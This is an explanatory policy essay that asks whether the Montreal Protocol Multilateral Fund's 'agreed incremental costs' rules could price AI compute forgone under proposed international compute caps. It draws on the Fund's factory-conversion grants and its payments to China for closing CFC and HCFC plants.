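# Pricing forgone AI compute by the rules of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

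## Paying states for AI compute they agree to give up

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit it, mostly because they worry that AI systems could become too capable for anyone to control. A state that accepts less compute than its rivals gives up income, and perhaps security, so it will want something in return. If it wants money, someone must decide how much to pay it.

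The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and since 1991 its Multilateral Fund (the Fund) has paid developing countries the extra cost of doing so. The Fund has applied its rule for these payments, "agreed incremental costs", to thousands of projects. Whether the same rule could set a fair payment for compute depends first on what a state would lose under a compute limit.

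### What a compute limit restricts

Large AI systems run mostly on accelerators, chips built for AI workloads. Analysts commonly convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second.

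An agreement can limit training runs or the stock of chips. A limit on training runs forbids anyone to use more than a given number of FLOP to make one model. Owners keep their chips and may still run existing models for customers. A limit on the stock of chips caps the number of accelerators an owner may have, or their combined speed. A compute quota is the most compute that a state may hold or use under an agreement. The state's forgone compute is what it would have had without the agreement, minus that quota.

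Ten thousand H100s working at half their top speed perform 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷. A low ceiling on training therefore idles most of a big cluster's training capacity without reducing its commercial capacity. A ceiling on the stock of chips, with no rule about training, mainly makes a patient developer wait longer.

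### The published proposals

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 whose main provision was a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold. The most detailed successor, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would approve and monitor those above 10²². Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. This cluster limit is consistent with the training limits, since sixteen H100s at half speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January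 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed ceiling.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification and set no threshold. The other four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and co-authors, a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, and one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button" on compute.

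| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | none | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

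The highest ceiling on training is a thousand times the lowest, so the cost to a state of accepting a compute limit can't be estimated until the limit is specified. The speed bans correspond to roughly 10,000 H100s in *A Narrow Path* and roughly 100,000 in Aguirre's proposal. These thresholds apply to whoever carries out the activity and do not allot a number of chips to each country, so a national quota would have to be added.

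Other designs restrict compute without taking any of it away. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of its compute that an AI company may spend on making models more capable. In the paper's worked example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company might well sell more in the short run, and it would mostly give up the next generation of models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) discusses a reserve that would hold back new chips and release them gradually. Existing compute would stay in use, and the total would still grow, but more slowly.

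Paying a state to hold fewer chips also requires counting its chips before and after. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Satellites can identify a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but a facility a tenth of that size looks much like a hospital or a hotel from above. States can also rent chips abroad, so a quota has to cover the compute a state uses as well as the chips it holds. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 came from data centres abroad.

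Much of the technology for such counting is unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) placed international compute proposals at a "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and noted that they depended on tools, such as on-chip metering, that were not yet good enough for the purpose.

By early December 2026 no government was known to have accepted a treaty limit on its own compute. The new dialogue between the United States and China covers testing methods and alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement records the two presidents' November understanding on military AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain hopes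 the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. But the four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) include no compute limit, and President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

### The Montreal Protocol and its Fund

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Some writers on AI already treat the protocol as a precedent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, compares the damage from CFCs with the environmental harm from data centres, because in both cases some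 of the harm falls on people outside the industry.

The Protocol at first covered CFCs and halons, a group of firefighting gases. Later amendments and adjustments extended it to several solvents, the fumigant methyl bromide, and HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to the ozone layer per tonne. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

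Members measure their use of each group of chemicals by the harm it can do. Every chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, with CFC-11 as the unit, and a country's consumption is the sum, over all the chemicals in a group, of

(production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential.

Cuts then follow a schedule and are set as percentages of a baseline. For CFCs, developed countries used 1986 as their baseline and had to reach zero by 1996, apart from a few exempted uses. Developing countries with Article 5 status used their average for 1995 to 1997. They had to hold consumption at that level from 1999, then reduce it to 50% below the baseline by 2005, 85% below by 2007 and zero by 2010.

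Article 5 of the Protocol defines which countries get the slower schedule. A country qualifies if it is a developing country and its yearly consumption of CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per head when it joined, or at any time from then until 1999. For a country of 50 million people, the limit is 15,000 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The threshold is based on chemical consumption rather than income, and both South Korea and Singapore have Article 5 status. It also favours populous countries. China qualified, and a similar test for accelerators might make it a recipient too, although its compute matters more to any agreement than that of almost any other state.

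Article 5 status also gives a country access to the Fund, which the members created in London in 1990 and developed countries finance. An Executive Committee of seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries approves the payments. The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying with the treaty compared with carrying on as before, less any savings. If a refrigerator factory spent $1 million on equipment for a CFC-free coolant and then saved $200,000 on materials, its incremental cost would be $800,000. The Fund covers only the part of this cost that the Committee and the recipient agree is payable, guided by a list of eligible costs.

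A factory that converts from CFCs still makes refrigerators. This keeps the calculation manageable, because the fund only has to work out what it costs to make them without CFCs, not what CFCs were worth to the country. Compute has no such replacement. Better algorithms come closest, since they let a developer get more from the same chips, but a rival outside the quota can use them too.

### Three kinds of loss

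A December 2026 search of research preprints and news found no published scheme that prices forgone compute by the Fund's rules, though the search was narrow and such a scheme may exist in a policy report or law journal. Under cap-and-trade, the subject of *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), owners can sell permits, so the price reflects what the highest bidder hopes to earn from the compute, whereas the Fund starts from the costs of the party that gives something up.

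A state under a quota faces three kinds of these costs, which differ mainly in the evidence a payer could ask for.

Losses on hardware and contracts already paid for are the best documented, because an owner who must switch off accelerators can produce invoices, leases and electricity contracts. These losses shrink with time, however. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips in a reserve lose value as newer hardware appears. The same holds for chips that a treaty has idled, so the purchase price soon overstates the loss. If the treaty limits only training, the loss is smaller still, because the owner can keep earning money by running existing models on the chips.

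Estimating the income from planned compute requires a forecast. Suppose that a state owns 100,000 accelerators, accepts a quota of 100,000 and claims that in three years it would otherwise have owned 400,000. It switches nothing off, yet by its own account it forgoes 300,000 accelerators in the third year. Inspectors cannot verify that claim by counting chips, because the state never bought them. Every recipient would therefore have a reason to claim ambitious plans.

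Other governments can change the forecast too. A United States rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, as ChinaTalk explains. China did not agree to this limit and receives nothing for it. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain, China would have less compute even without a treaty, and so less to give up in return for payment. An American negotiator could argue this, and a Chinese one would presumably answer that export controls should not lower the price of a concession.

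Options are the hardest of the three to document. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, beyond the profit expected from acting now. A state at its compute quota, for example, gives up the choice to train a much larger model if that later proves worthwhile. The more uncertain the future of AI, the more that choice may be worth, and the less of its value an income forecast captures. In introducing their draft, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would bring losses of this sort, including forgone beneficial capabilities and the end of the American lead, but they give no figure for either. Ecuador faced a comparable problem in 2007, when it asked other countries to pay it for leaving an oil field untouched.

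Compute also gives states military options, whose value depends on how much compute their rivals have. Each state may lose little if all accept the same proportional cut, but a state with a smaller quota than its rivals loses more and cannot make up the difference by spending the payment on chips. Governments already talk about compute in these terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ukraine had to price a different military asset in the 1990s, when it gave up the nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its soil.

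This part of the price also depends on the quality of inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state that honours its quota would have to consider that a rival might have such a cluster, and could reasonably ask for more money or better inspection before it signs.

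## How the Fund prices a factory conversion

A refrigerator factory that stops using a restricted coolant usually has to change some of its machinery too. Its government can ask the Fund to pay for this. An agency such as the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) helps draw up a proposal with itemised costs, the Fund's secretariat reviews the items, and the Executive Committee decides. By the end of 2025 the Committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). That averages about $420,000 a project, although the total also covers training, government ozone offices and the agencies' own fees.

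### What the Fund will pay for

The Protocol's members adopted an "indicative list" of payable costs when they created the Fund in 1990, and again with almost the same wording in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* gives the 1992 text, which begins with four principles. The Committee should choose the most cost-effective option, taking the recipient's industrial strategy into account. It should ensure that no request counts a cost twice. Savings count against the cost, case by case. Finally, the money is an incentive to adopt ozone-safe technology early, so the Committee must decide how long payments should last in each sector.

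That last principle matters for reusing the method, because an incentive only has to be large enough to make an owner convert, whereas full compensation has to cover the whole loss. The drafters did ask for careful thought about how to avoid deindustrialisation and lost export revenue, but neither loss is among the costs that the list makes payable.

Those costs fall into three groups. Chemical producers can claim for supplying substitutes, which includes converting a plant or building a new one of equal capacity, as well as patents, royalties, retraining, raw materials and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. This group can also cover plants that close early without a replacement, which the Fund prices separately. Manufacturers that use a chemical to make something else, such as refrigerators or foam, can claim for new equipment, patents, retraining, research and operating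 costs. The third group is end use, meaning equipment already in service, such as a supermarket's freezers. The Fund can pay for modifying or replacing this equipment early, for collecting and recycling old chemicals, and for technical advice.

The Committee has been cautious about funding end users. Under the Multilateral Fund's *Decision 28/44* (1999), projects to convert their commercial refrigeration got priority only in countries that already enforced controls on CFCs and on equipment that used them. Without such controls, the Fund might have paid one shop to convert while another bought a new CFC freezer.

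The list is open-ended. The Committee can decide to pay other incremental costs, but only if a country identifies and quantifies them, which excludes real losses that nobody can quantify.

### The formula

In simplified form, the calculation for a manufacturer is:

incremental cost = capital cost of conversion + extra operating cost during a transition period − savings

maximum grant = incremental cost × eligible share, or threshold × kilograms of chemical replaced per year, whichever is lower

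The eligible share is what remains after the Fund deducts capacity that was installed late, is foreign-owned or produces for export. The threshold is a maximum price per kilogram, which differs by industry.

Capital costs are usually the easiest to check because suppliers can quote prices for the equipment. A factory that switches to isobutane, a common refrigerator coolant, needs new charging machines, as well as leak detectors and ventilation because the gas is flammable.

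Operating costs are harder to price because they can last as long as the factory does. If a new coolant adds $100,000 a year and the Fund pays for six months, the factory receives $50,000 and must then absorb the extra cost or pass it on to customers. Operating costs can be a tiny part of a request. In *Investment Project for phasing out of CFC's at Gacol Nigeria Ltd*, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization asked for $532,450 for investment, $69,585 for agency overheads and $2,822 for six months of operating costs. Operating costs were less than 0.5% of the $604,857 total.

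Operating costs can also be hard to estimate. In 2016 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported that the Fund's secretariat could not determine them for certain foams made with hydrofluoroolefins, a newer family of chemicals, because small changes in the assumptions could greatly change the total. This happened even though foam is a fairly simple case, in which an engineer knows the product and can look up the price of every ingredient.

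Savings reduce the claim, and the Committee has recently gone further with energy-efficiency projects, which may pay for themselves. In July 2026 it approved about $44 million for two revolving funds, which use repayments from one project to finance the next, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). One fund is in Thailand, and Colombia, Ghana and Jordan share the other. The money returns to the Multilateral Fund after eight years.

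A hypothetical factory replaces 100,000 kilograms of HFC coolant a year. New equipment costs $1.2 million, the transition adds $300,000 in operating costs, and the factory saves $100,000 on materials, so its incremental cost is $1.4 million. If a company from a developed country owns a fifth of the factory, the payable amount drops to $1.12 million. The current threshold for household refrigerators is $13.76 per kilogram, which caps funding at $1.376 million, so the payable amount stays at $1.12 million. If all the owners were local, the incremental cost would exceed the cap by $24,000, which the factory would have to find elsewhere.

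### Deductions

The Fund pays nothing for capacity installed after a cut-off date, because otherwise a company could build a plant that uses the old chemical just to claim the grant for converting it. For CFCs the date was 25 July 1995, and the Committee chose it at a meeting that opened the next day, so nobody could rush to qualify. For HFCs the date is 1 January 2020 for most Article 5 countries and 1 January 2024 for a second group, which includes India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia (Multilateral Fund, 2025). Members set these dates in 2016, so companies had more than three years in the first group, and more than seven in the second, to install HFC equipment and still qualify. A cut-off without notice prevents companies from installing equipment just to qualify, but it also penalises an owner who ordered a plant in good faith a few months earlier.

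The Fund deducts for foreign ownership because its purpose is to help developing countries comply with the Protocol. If a company from a developed country owns 40% of a factory, the Fund treats 40% of the incremental cost as that company's responsibility.

The Fund also reduces the grant for exports to developed countries, although it ignores a small share. The argument is that a factory selling to customers who no longer accept CFC products would have had to convert anyway, so the treaty did not cause that part of the cost.

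The paperwork for an Indonesian project shows where these deductions enter the calculation. UNDP proposed to eliminate 1,072 tonnes of CFC use in refrigerator servicing, at a cost of $4,912,300. The cover sheet lists local ownership as 100% and exports as 0%, so the requested grant equals the full cost, or $4.58 per kilogram.

Another rule prevents a country from claiming twice for the same kilogram. Each country with a manufacturing industry has a starting point, the total consumption that the Fund will help it eliminate, and every approved project reduces what remains. The Committee has put off considering the level of the starting point for HFCs until its last meeting of 2029, when many projects will already be under way.

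### Ceilings per kilogram

The Committee introduced cost-effectiveness thresholds in March 1995. It divides the proposed grant by the kilograms of chemical that the factory will stop using each year, then compares the result with the threshold for that industry. For CFCs it weighted the kilograms by ozone-depleting potential, which made little difference because the common CFCs have a potential of about 1. For HFCs it uses the actual weight. The Committee took from 2017 to December 2024 to agree on the HFC guidelines, which also limit how much of the grant can go towards operating costs.

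| Industry | CFC threshold, 1995 ($/kg) | HFC threshold, 2024 ($/kg) | HFC operating-cost limit, 2024 ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | 13.76 | 13.76 | 5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 15.21 | 16.50 | 5.50 |
| Rigid polyurethane foam | 7.83 | 9.00 | 5.20 |
| Flexible polyurethane foam | 6.23 | 9.00 | 5.20 |

The figure for household refrigerators is the same in both lists, although US consumer prices roughly doubled between the two decisions. The comparison is loose because the lists apply to different chemicals, but it suggests that precedent, as well as engineering costs, influenced the current ceiling. The Committee has set no HFC threshold for industrial and transport refrigeration and decides case by case.

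Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small factories, so their ceilings are higher. The ceiling rises by 32% for a refrigeration or air-conditioning firm that uses 15 tonnes of HFCs a year or less, and by 40% for a foam maker that uses 20 tonnes or less. To keep larger companies out, the Committee denies the increase to any refrigeration or air-conditioning firm that makes more than 40,000 units a year or is owned even partly by a multinational.

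Even the higher ceiling can be well below what a small plant has received in the past. UNDP expected a conversion to isobutane in Zimbabwe to replace about 14.5 tonnes of HFC-134a a year on two production lines. UNDP's *Annual Work Plan 2023* (2023) identifies the plant as Capri and lists $462,841 from the Fund, including a French contribution. That is about $32 per kilogram. The 2024 guidelines, with the supplement for small firms, would allow about $263,000.

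A threshold is also a simple check on a proposal's arithmetic. The Nigerian request for Gacol listed a cost of $12.37 per kilogram, but its own figures, $604,857 to replace 2.8 tonnes, work out to $216 per kilogram.

The Committee has dropped itemised pricing for the smallest consumers. Many countries use HFCs only to repair existing equipment. Such a country can receive $135,000 for a 10% cut if it used less than 15 tonnes a year in its baseline period, and $360,000 if it used 300 to 360 tonnes. This works out at $135 for each kilogram cut for a country that used 10 tonnes a year, and about $10 for one that used 350. Training customs officers and technicians costs a good deal even in a country that imports very little, so a single price per kilogram would underfund small countries.

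### A refrigerator factory in Bangladesh

Making household refrigerators accounted for about 27% of Bangladesh's HFC use in 2015, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *HFC consumption in Bangladesh*. In June 2017, UNEP published a proposal to convert a refrigerator factory and a compressor factory owned by Walton, the country's largest refrigerator maker, from HFC-134a to isobutane.

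In May 2019, almost two years after the proposal, the government and UNDP signed an agreement to carry out the conversion with a $3.3 million grant from the Fund. The Financial Express reported that Walton contributed the same amount, so the project cost about $6.6 million.

*HCFC Phase-Out Management Plan Stage II*, an article by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB that also covers a separate plan for HCFCs, reports that the change from HFC-134a to isobutane cut yearly HFC emissions by about 230 tonnes. The Committee had not yet set thresholds for HFCs, but if Walton's use of HFCs fell by the same amount, the old CFC threshold of $13.76 per kilogram would have justified a grant of $3.16 million. The actual grant, about $14.35 per kilogram, was much closer to that threshold than to the project's full cost of almost $29 per kilogram. It may have exceeded the threshold because the announced figure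 included UNDP's fee.

The Fund did not necessarily underpay Walton by $3.3 million. Walton may have spent some of its own money on upgrades or extra capacity, which the Fund does not count as incremental costs. It may also have expected to sell more of its new models, since the project's backers forecast electricity savings of 42 million kilowatt-hours.

Walton had received help before, when UNDP supported the company in giving up HCFCs in 2011. Under the current rules, a company that moved from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs can claim again for its next conversion on the same terms as a first-time applicant.

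### What "agreed" means

The Protocol commits the Fund to meeting "all agreed incremental costs". "All" suggests full reimbursement, but only for costs that both sides accept, because they must be "agreed". The political scientist Frank Biermann examined how the members applied this phrase in *Financing environmental policies in the South* (1997) and drew lessons for the 1992 climate and biodiversity treaties, which have similar financial arrangements and promise "agreed full incremental costs". He called the equal voting power of developing countries in the Fund an "almost revolutionary precedent" in North–South relations.

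An agreed cost is negotiated, so it depends partly on who can refuse, whereas a full cost would be a fact about the recipient's economy that an economist could try to measure. Under the voting rule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Appendices to Decision II/8*, the Committee's members seek consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones, so either group can block a proposal. But the two groups don't quite have equal bargaining power, because when a grant fails, the payers keep their money and the factory gets nothing.

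A grant can fall short of a factory's loss because the list omits a cost, the transition period ends before the extra expense does, or the threshold reduces the total. The agreed sum can still be fair because the recipient was willing to convert for that amount, even if it does not measure everything the recipient lost.

The ceiling is not a standard price either. UNEP records that in 2026 a task force estimated the cost of the last HCFC conversions in 15 countries in two ways, once from the thresholds and once from the average cost of past projects. It probably would not have needed both estimates if the Committee always paid the maximum.

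In 1994 two recipient countries, India and Malaysia, proposed an amendment to the list, and the members sent it to a working group together with any related proposals from other countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/18* records this step but does not describe the amendment. The Secretariat still publishes the 1992 text of the list, so the proposal apparently failed. Members can still change the list, and the Multilateral Fund noted in 2025 that they might add the costs of switching to chemicals with less effect on the climate.

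### The need for a substitute

All these calculations assume a substitute that does the same job, and accelerators have none. Walton went on making refrigerators, so the Fund never had to put a price on refrigeration itself.

Substitutes also made the total cost easier to predict. When members agreed to set up the Fund in 1990, they amended the Protocol's preamble to state that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable", a passage reprinted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

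The Fund can pay for a substitute that may later need to be replaced. HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many products before governments decided to restrict HFCs as well. Because this could happen again, the current guidelines let a company that used the Fund's money to adopt a less harmful HFC, when nothing better was available, return for another conversion if its country needs one to reach the final HFC target.

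Governments generally exempted uses that had no adequate substitute. Some countries with very hot climates have an exemption for HFCs in certain cooling equipment, and the Fund pays nothing towards replacing those HFCs while the exemption lasts. Developing countries must stop almost all use of HCFCs by 2030, but until 2040 they may use an average of 2.5% of their baseline a year for a few purposes. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel lists these as servicing existing cooling and fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical sprays for burns. Because these users keep their chemicals, the Fund has never had to work out what giving them up would cost.

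## Payments to China for closing CFC and HCFC plants

Walton could fill its refrigerators with a different gas, but the chemical companies that made the old gas had to stop selling it. The Fund has paid some of these companies to close plants. Its largest closure agreements are with China, one in 1999 for CFCs and one in 2013 for HCFCs. These agreements are the closest precedent for paying a state to hold less compute, because the money replaces income lost when production stops.

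### The CFC agreements of 1999

The Executive Committee spent well over a year preparing the first agreement. Six of its members, including China and India, met as a subgroup to work out guidelines for compensating the owners of closed plants. The Multilateral Fund's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Tenth Meeting of the Parties* (1998) records that the Committee also set aside $600,000 for technical audits, which covered CFC plants in China and India. Owners who expect payment for lost capacity have a reason to overstate it, so the payers wanted figures from their own engineers. The Committee let China submit a proposal informally before the audited data were final.

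In March 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to reduce and then close its entire CFC production capacity. The Multilateral Fund's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) confirms the sum. Neither report breaks down the sum or gives China's opening request, so they don't show how much China lowered its request.

The usual ingredients of such a price are clearer. When the Committee listed the payable costs of closing HFC plants in December 2024, it included lost profit, compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling, according to the Multilateral Fund. The CFC negotiators presumably weighed similar items. In simplified form:

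closure payment = profit lost over the plant's remaining years + payments to workers + dismantling − resale value

Suppose a plant makes 5,000 tonnes a year at a profit of 40 cents a kilogram, or $2 million a year. Closing it costs another $2.5 million for workers and demolition, and nothing can be resold. Money due later is worth less today, so the table discounts future profit by 8% a year.

| Hypothetical plant | Years of profit lost | Lost profit today | Total payment | Per kilogram of yearly output |
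|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer plant | 8 | $11.5 million | $14.0 million | $2.80 |
| Old plant | 3 | $5.2 million | $7.7 million | $1.53 |
| Newer plant, legal deadline in 5 years | 5 | $8.0 million | $10.5 million | $2.10 |

The older plant's price is slightly more than half the newer one's, although both make the same amount. The last row is open to dispute. The owner has lost all eight years of profit compared with carrying on as before. A payer would reply that the government has already signed a treaty ending production in five years, so the owner could never have earned the last three years of profit.

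India reached its own agreement in October 1999, and the Committee approved it the following month. India was to receive $82 million over ten years for closing its CFC production and "eventually HCFC production capacity". The agreement therefore covered HCFC plants that the treaty allowed India to run for many more years.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports a later estimate by the Fund's secretariat that closing CFC plants cost $2.88 to $3.86 per kilogram of production, with an average of $3.45. At those rates, $150 million would pay for closing plants that made roughly 39,000 to 52,000 tonnes a year, and $82 million for 21,000 to 28,000 tonnes. The range includes extra money the Fund paid under some plans for closing sooner, so it slightly overstates the basic price.

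Paying over ten years gave the Committee leverage over both countries. It also suited the Fund, which had $19.6 million available in late November 1999 and could not have paid the combined $232 million at once. The Committee had already used instalments for halons. In 1997 it approved $62 million in principle for China's halon industry, then released the money yearly as long as China kept to its schedule. Delay lowers the present value of a payment, though. At 5% interest, ten yearly payments of $15 million, starting after one year, are worth about $116 million at the outset.

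China closed its CFC and halon capacity almost three years ahead of schedule, according to the World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant to End Production of Ozone-Depleting Global-Warming Gases* (2013). However, some Chinese firms later made CFC-11 illegally.

### The HCFC agreement of 2013

By 2013 China made 92% of the developing countries' HCFCs. Other developing countries bought nearly half of its output, so closing Chinese plants would also help them meet their own limits. In April 2013 the Committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end production for controlled uses by 2030. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives the figure as $380 million. $385 million is probably right, since the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel takes it from the agreement itself and ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs*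 (2013) also reports it.

China was already bound to cut production when it negotiated this price. In 2007 the Protocol's members had moved the HCFC deadlines forward. The new schedule required developing countries to freeze production in 2013 and then reduce it by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 and 97.5% by 2030.

China agreed to dismantle the production lines it closed. A plant that is only switched off can be restarted after the last payment. The Committee had applied a similar rule to other projects since March 1998, when it decided that no project could go ahead until the owner had committed to destroying the old equipment or making it unusable.

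China also agreed to retire idle capacity. Under the lost-profit method, an idle plant is worth almost nothing because it earns nothing. But if the idle plants had stayed, a company could have closed a working plant, collected the money and started up an idle one. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* describes the $385 million as payment for retiring both working and idle capacity, without a separate price for the latter. An idle plant is valuable mainly because its owner could restart it, so this is about as close as the Fund has come to buying an option. A compute treaty would face the same problem with accelerators that a state owns but has not plugged in.

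China also agreed that no plant receiving money from the Fund would switch to producing HCFCs for feedstock, meaning raw material for other products such as Teflon. The Protocol doesn't limit this use because the process is assumed to consume the chemical. Without the rule, a plant could have accepted compensation for leaving the refrigerant market and then sold the same gas to a plastics company. China had to dismantle only the lines that made HCFCs solely for controlled uses, so it kept an HCFC industry, with its engineers and equipment.

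A similar distinction between training models and serving customers would be harder to enforce, because the same chips do both and their owner could switch between the two without rebuilding anything.

The Fund pays only after checking production. The World Bank, which helped China design the plan, described the first $95 million as payment for "verified annual reductions". The money was to cover four years, and the Fund would verify progress before approving more. Any interest China earned on the money would reduce later payments, so China gained nothing by holding the cash.

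The term on by-products was much weaker. Making HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, also creates HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and China promised only its "best efforts" to manage such by-products. In *China deal will prevent 8bn tonnes of greenhouse gases*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, welcomed the closures but wanted a formal pledge to destroy HFC-23 at every Chinese plant, including those making feedstock. The agreement tied money to the quantity of HCFCs produced, but its published terms did not tie money to HFC-23 in the same way.

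### Nine cents a kilogram

The Chinese government estimated that the agreement would eliminate more than 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs by 2030. Dividing $385 million by 4.3 billion kilograms gives about 9 cents a kilogram.

The estimate probably assumes that production would otherwise have grown. According to the World Bank, the first 10% cut amounted to 47,000 tonnes a year, which implies a starting level of about 470,000 tonnes. If China had stayed at that level without the treaty, the scheduled cuts would add up to only about 2.6 million tonnes by the end of 2029, and the price would be 15 cents per kilogram. The Fund's total is the same under either estimate, but a payment at a fixed rate per kilogram avoided would have been over 60% larger using the Chinese figure.

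Neither number is comparable with the CFC price, which relates to a single year's production. The same $385 million looks very different depending on the quantity chosen:

| What the payment is divided by | Quantity | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| All production avoided by 2030, on China's estimate | 4.3 million tonnes | $0.09 |
| Scheduled cuts from the starting level, to the end of 2029 | 2.6 million tonnes | $0.15 |
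| One year's production at the starting level | 470,000 tonnes | $0.82 |
| One year's production, weighted by ozone-depleting potential | 29,122 tonnes | $13.22 |

The secretariat's own figure for the agreement is $0.86, close to the third row. By weight, China accepted about a quarter of the average price for closing CFC plants, but by ozone damage the Fund agreed to pay almost four times as much as it did for CFCs, because an HCFC does far less harm per kilogram. Companies sell chemicals by weight, so weight is the better guide to what owners lost. Negotiators over compute would face a similar choice between counting chips and measuring the risk that the chips create.

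China's negotiators have not published their reasons for accepting the price, but several features of the deal help to explain it, and the deadline is probably the most important. China had already agreed to stop producing HCFCs, so it could not sell the Fund a right to produce them in 2035. If it had rejected the offer, it would have faced the same deadline without the Fund's money.

The schedule also left owners many years of sales, since they could produce up to 90% of the starting level until the end of 2019 and up to 65% until the end of 2024. A plant that was already old in 2013 might have needed replacement or expensive repairs before 2030 anyway, in which case closing it would cost its owner little. A shrinking national quota may even help the remaining plants if scarcity raises the price of their product.

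Chinese companies could also sell substitutes such as HFCs. China produced about 719,000 tonnes of HFCs in 2024, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. A chemical company that gave up one refrigerant could try to grow by selling its replacement, an option that data-centre owners under a compute limit would not have.

The 9 cents covers only the producers' share of the cost. The Fund pays separately for customers to convert, and in 2013 China was also receiving $73 million to help its foam manufacturers reach the first HCFC target. The customers' share has since grown. The panel expects the last stage of plant closures to cost $47 million, while the lower of its two estimates for finishing the phase-out among China's remaining HCFC users is about $334 million, before a deduction for foreign ownership. A compute payment that covered only the owners of data centres would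 similarly leave out the businesses, hospitals and universities that rent computing power from them.

### What China has received

The $385 million was a ceiling, and the Fund may pay much less. By the panel's May 2026 study, the Committee had approved $95 million for the first stage and $67 million for the second. The plan for the third stage is $47.08 million over six years, half of it in 2027–2029. If the Fund adds nothing more, the total will be about $209 million, or 54% of the ceiling, and the price per kilogram of avoided production, using China's own estimate of that production, will drop to about 5 cents.

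The price per kilogram also fell sharply after the first stage. The first $95 million bought a cut of 47,000 tonnes a year, which is about $2 a kilogram. The secretariat put the second stage at 30 cents a kilogram. For the third, the Fund's business plan lists $23.54 million to eliminate 4,146 tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential. If all of that is HCFC-22, which has a potential of 0.055, the actual weight is about 75,000 tonnes and the price is 31 cents a kilogram.

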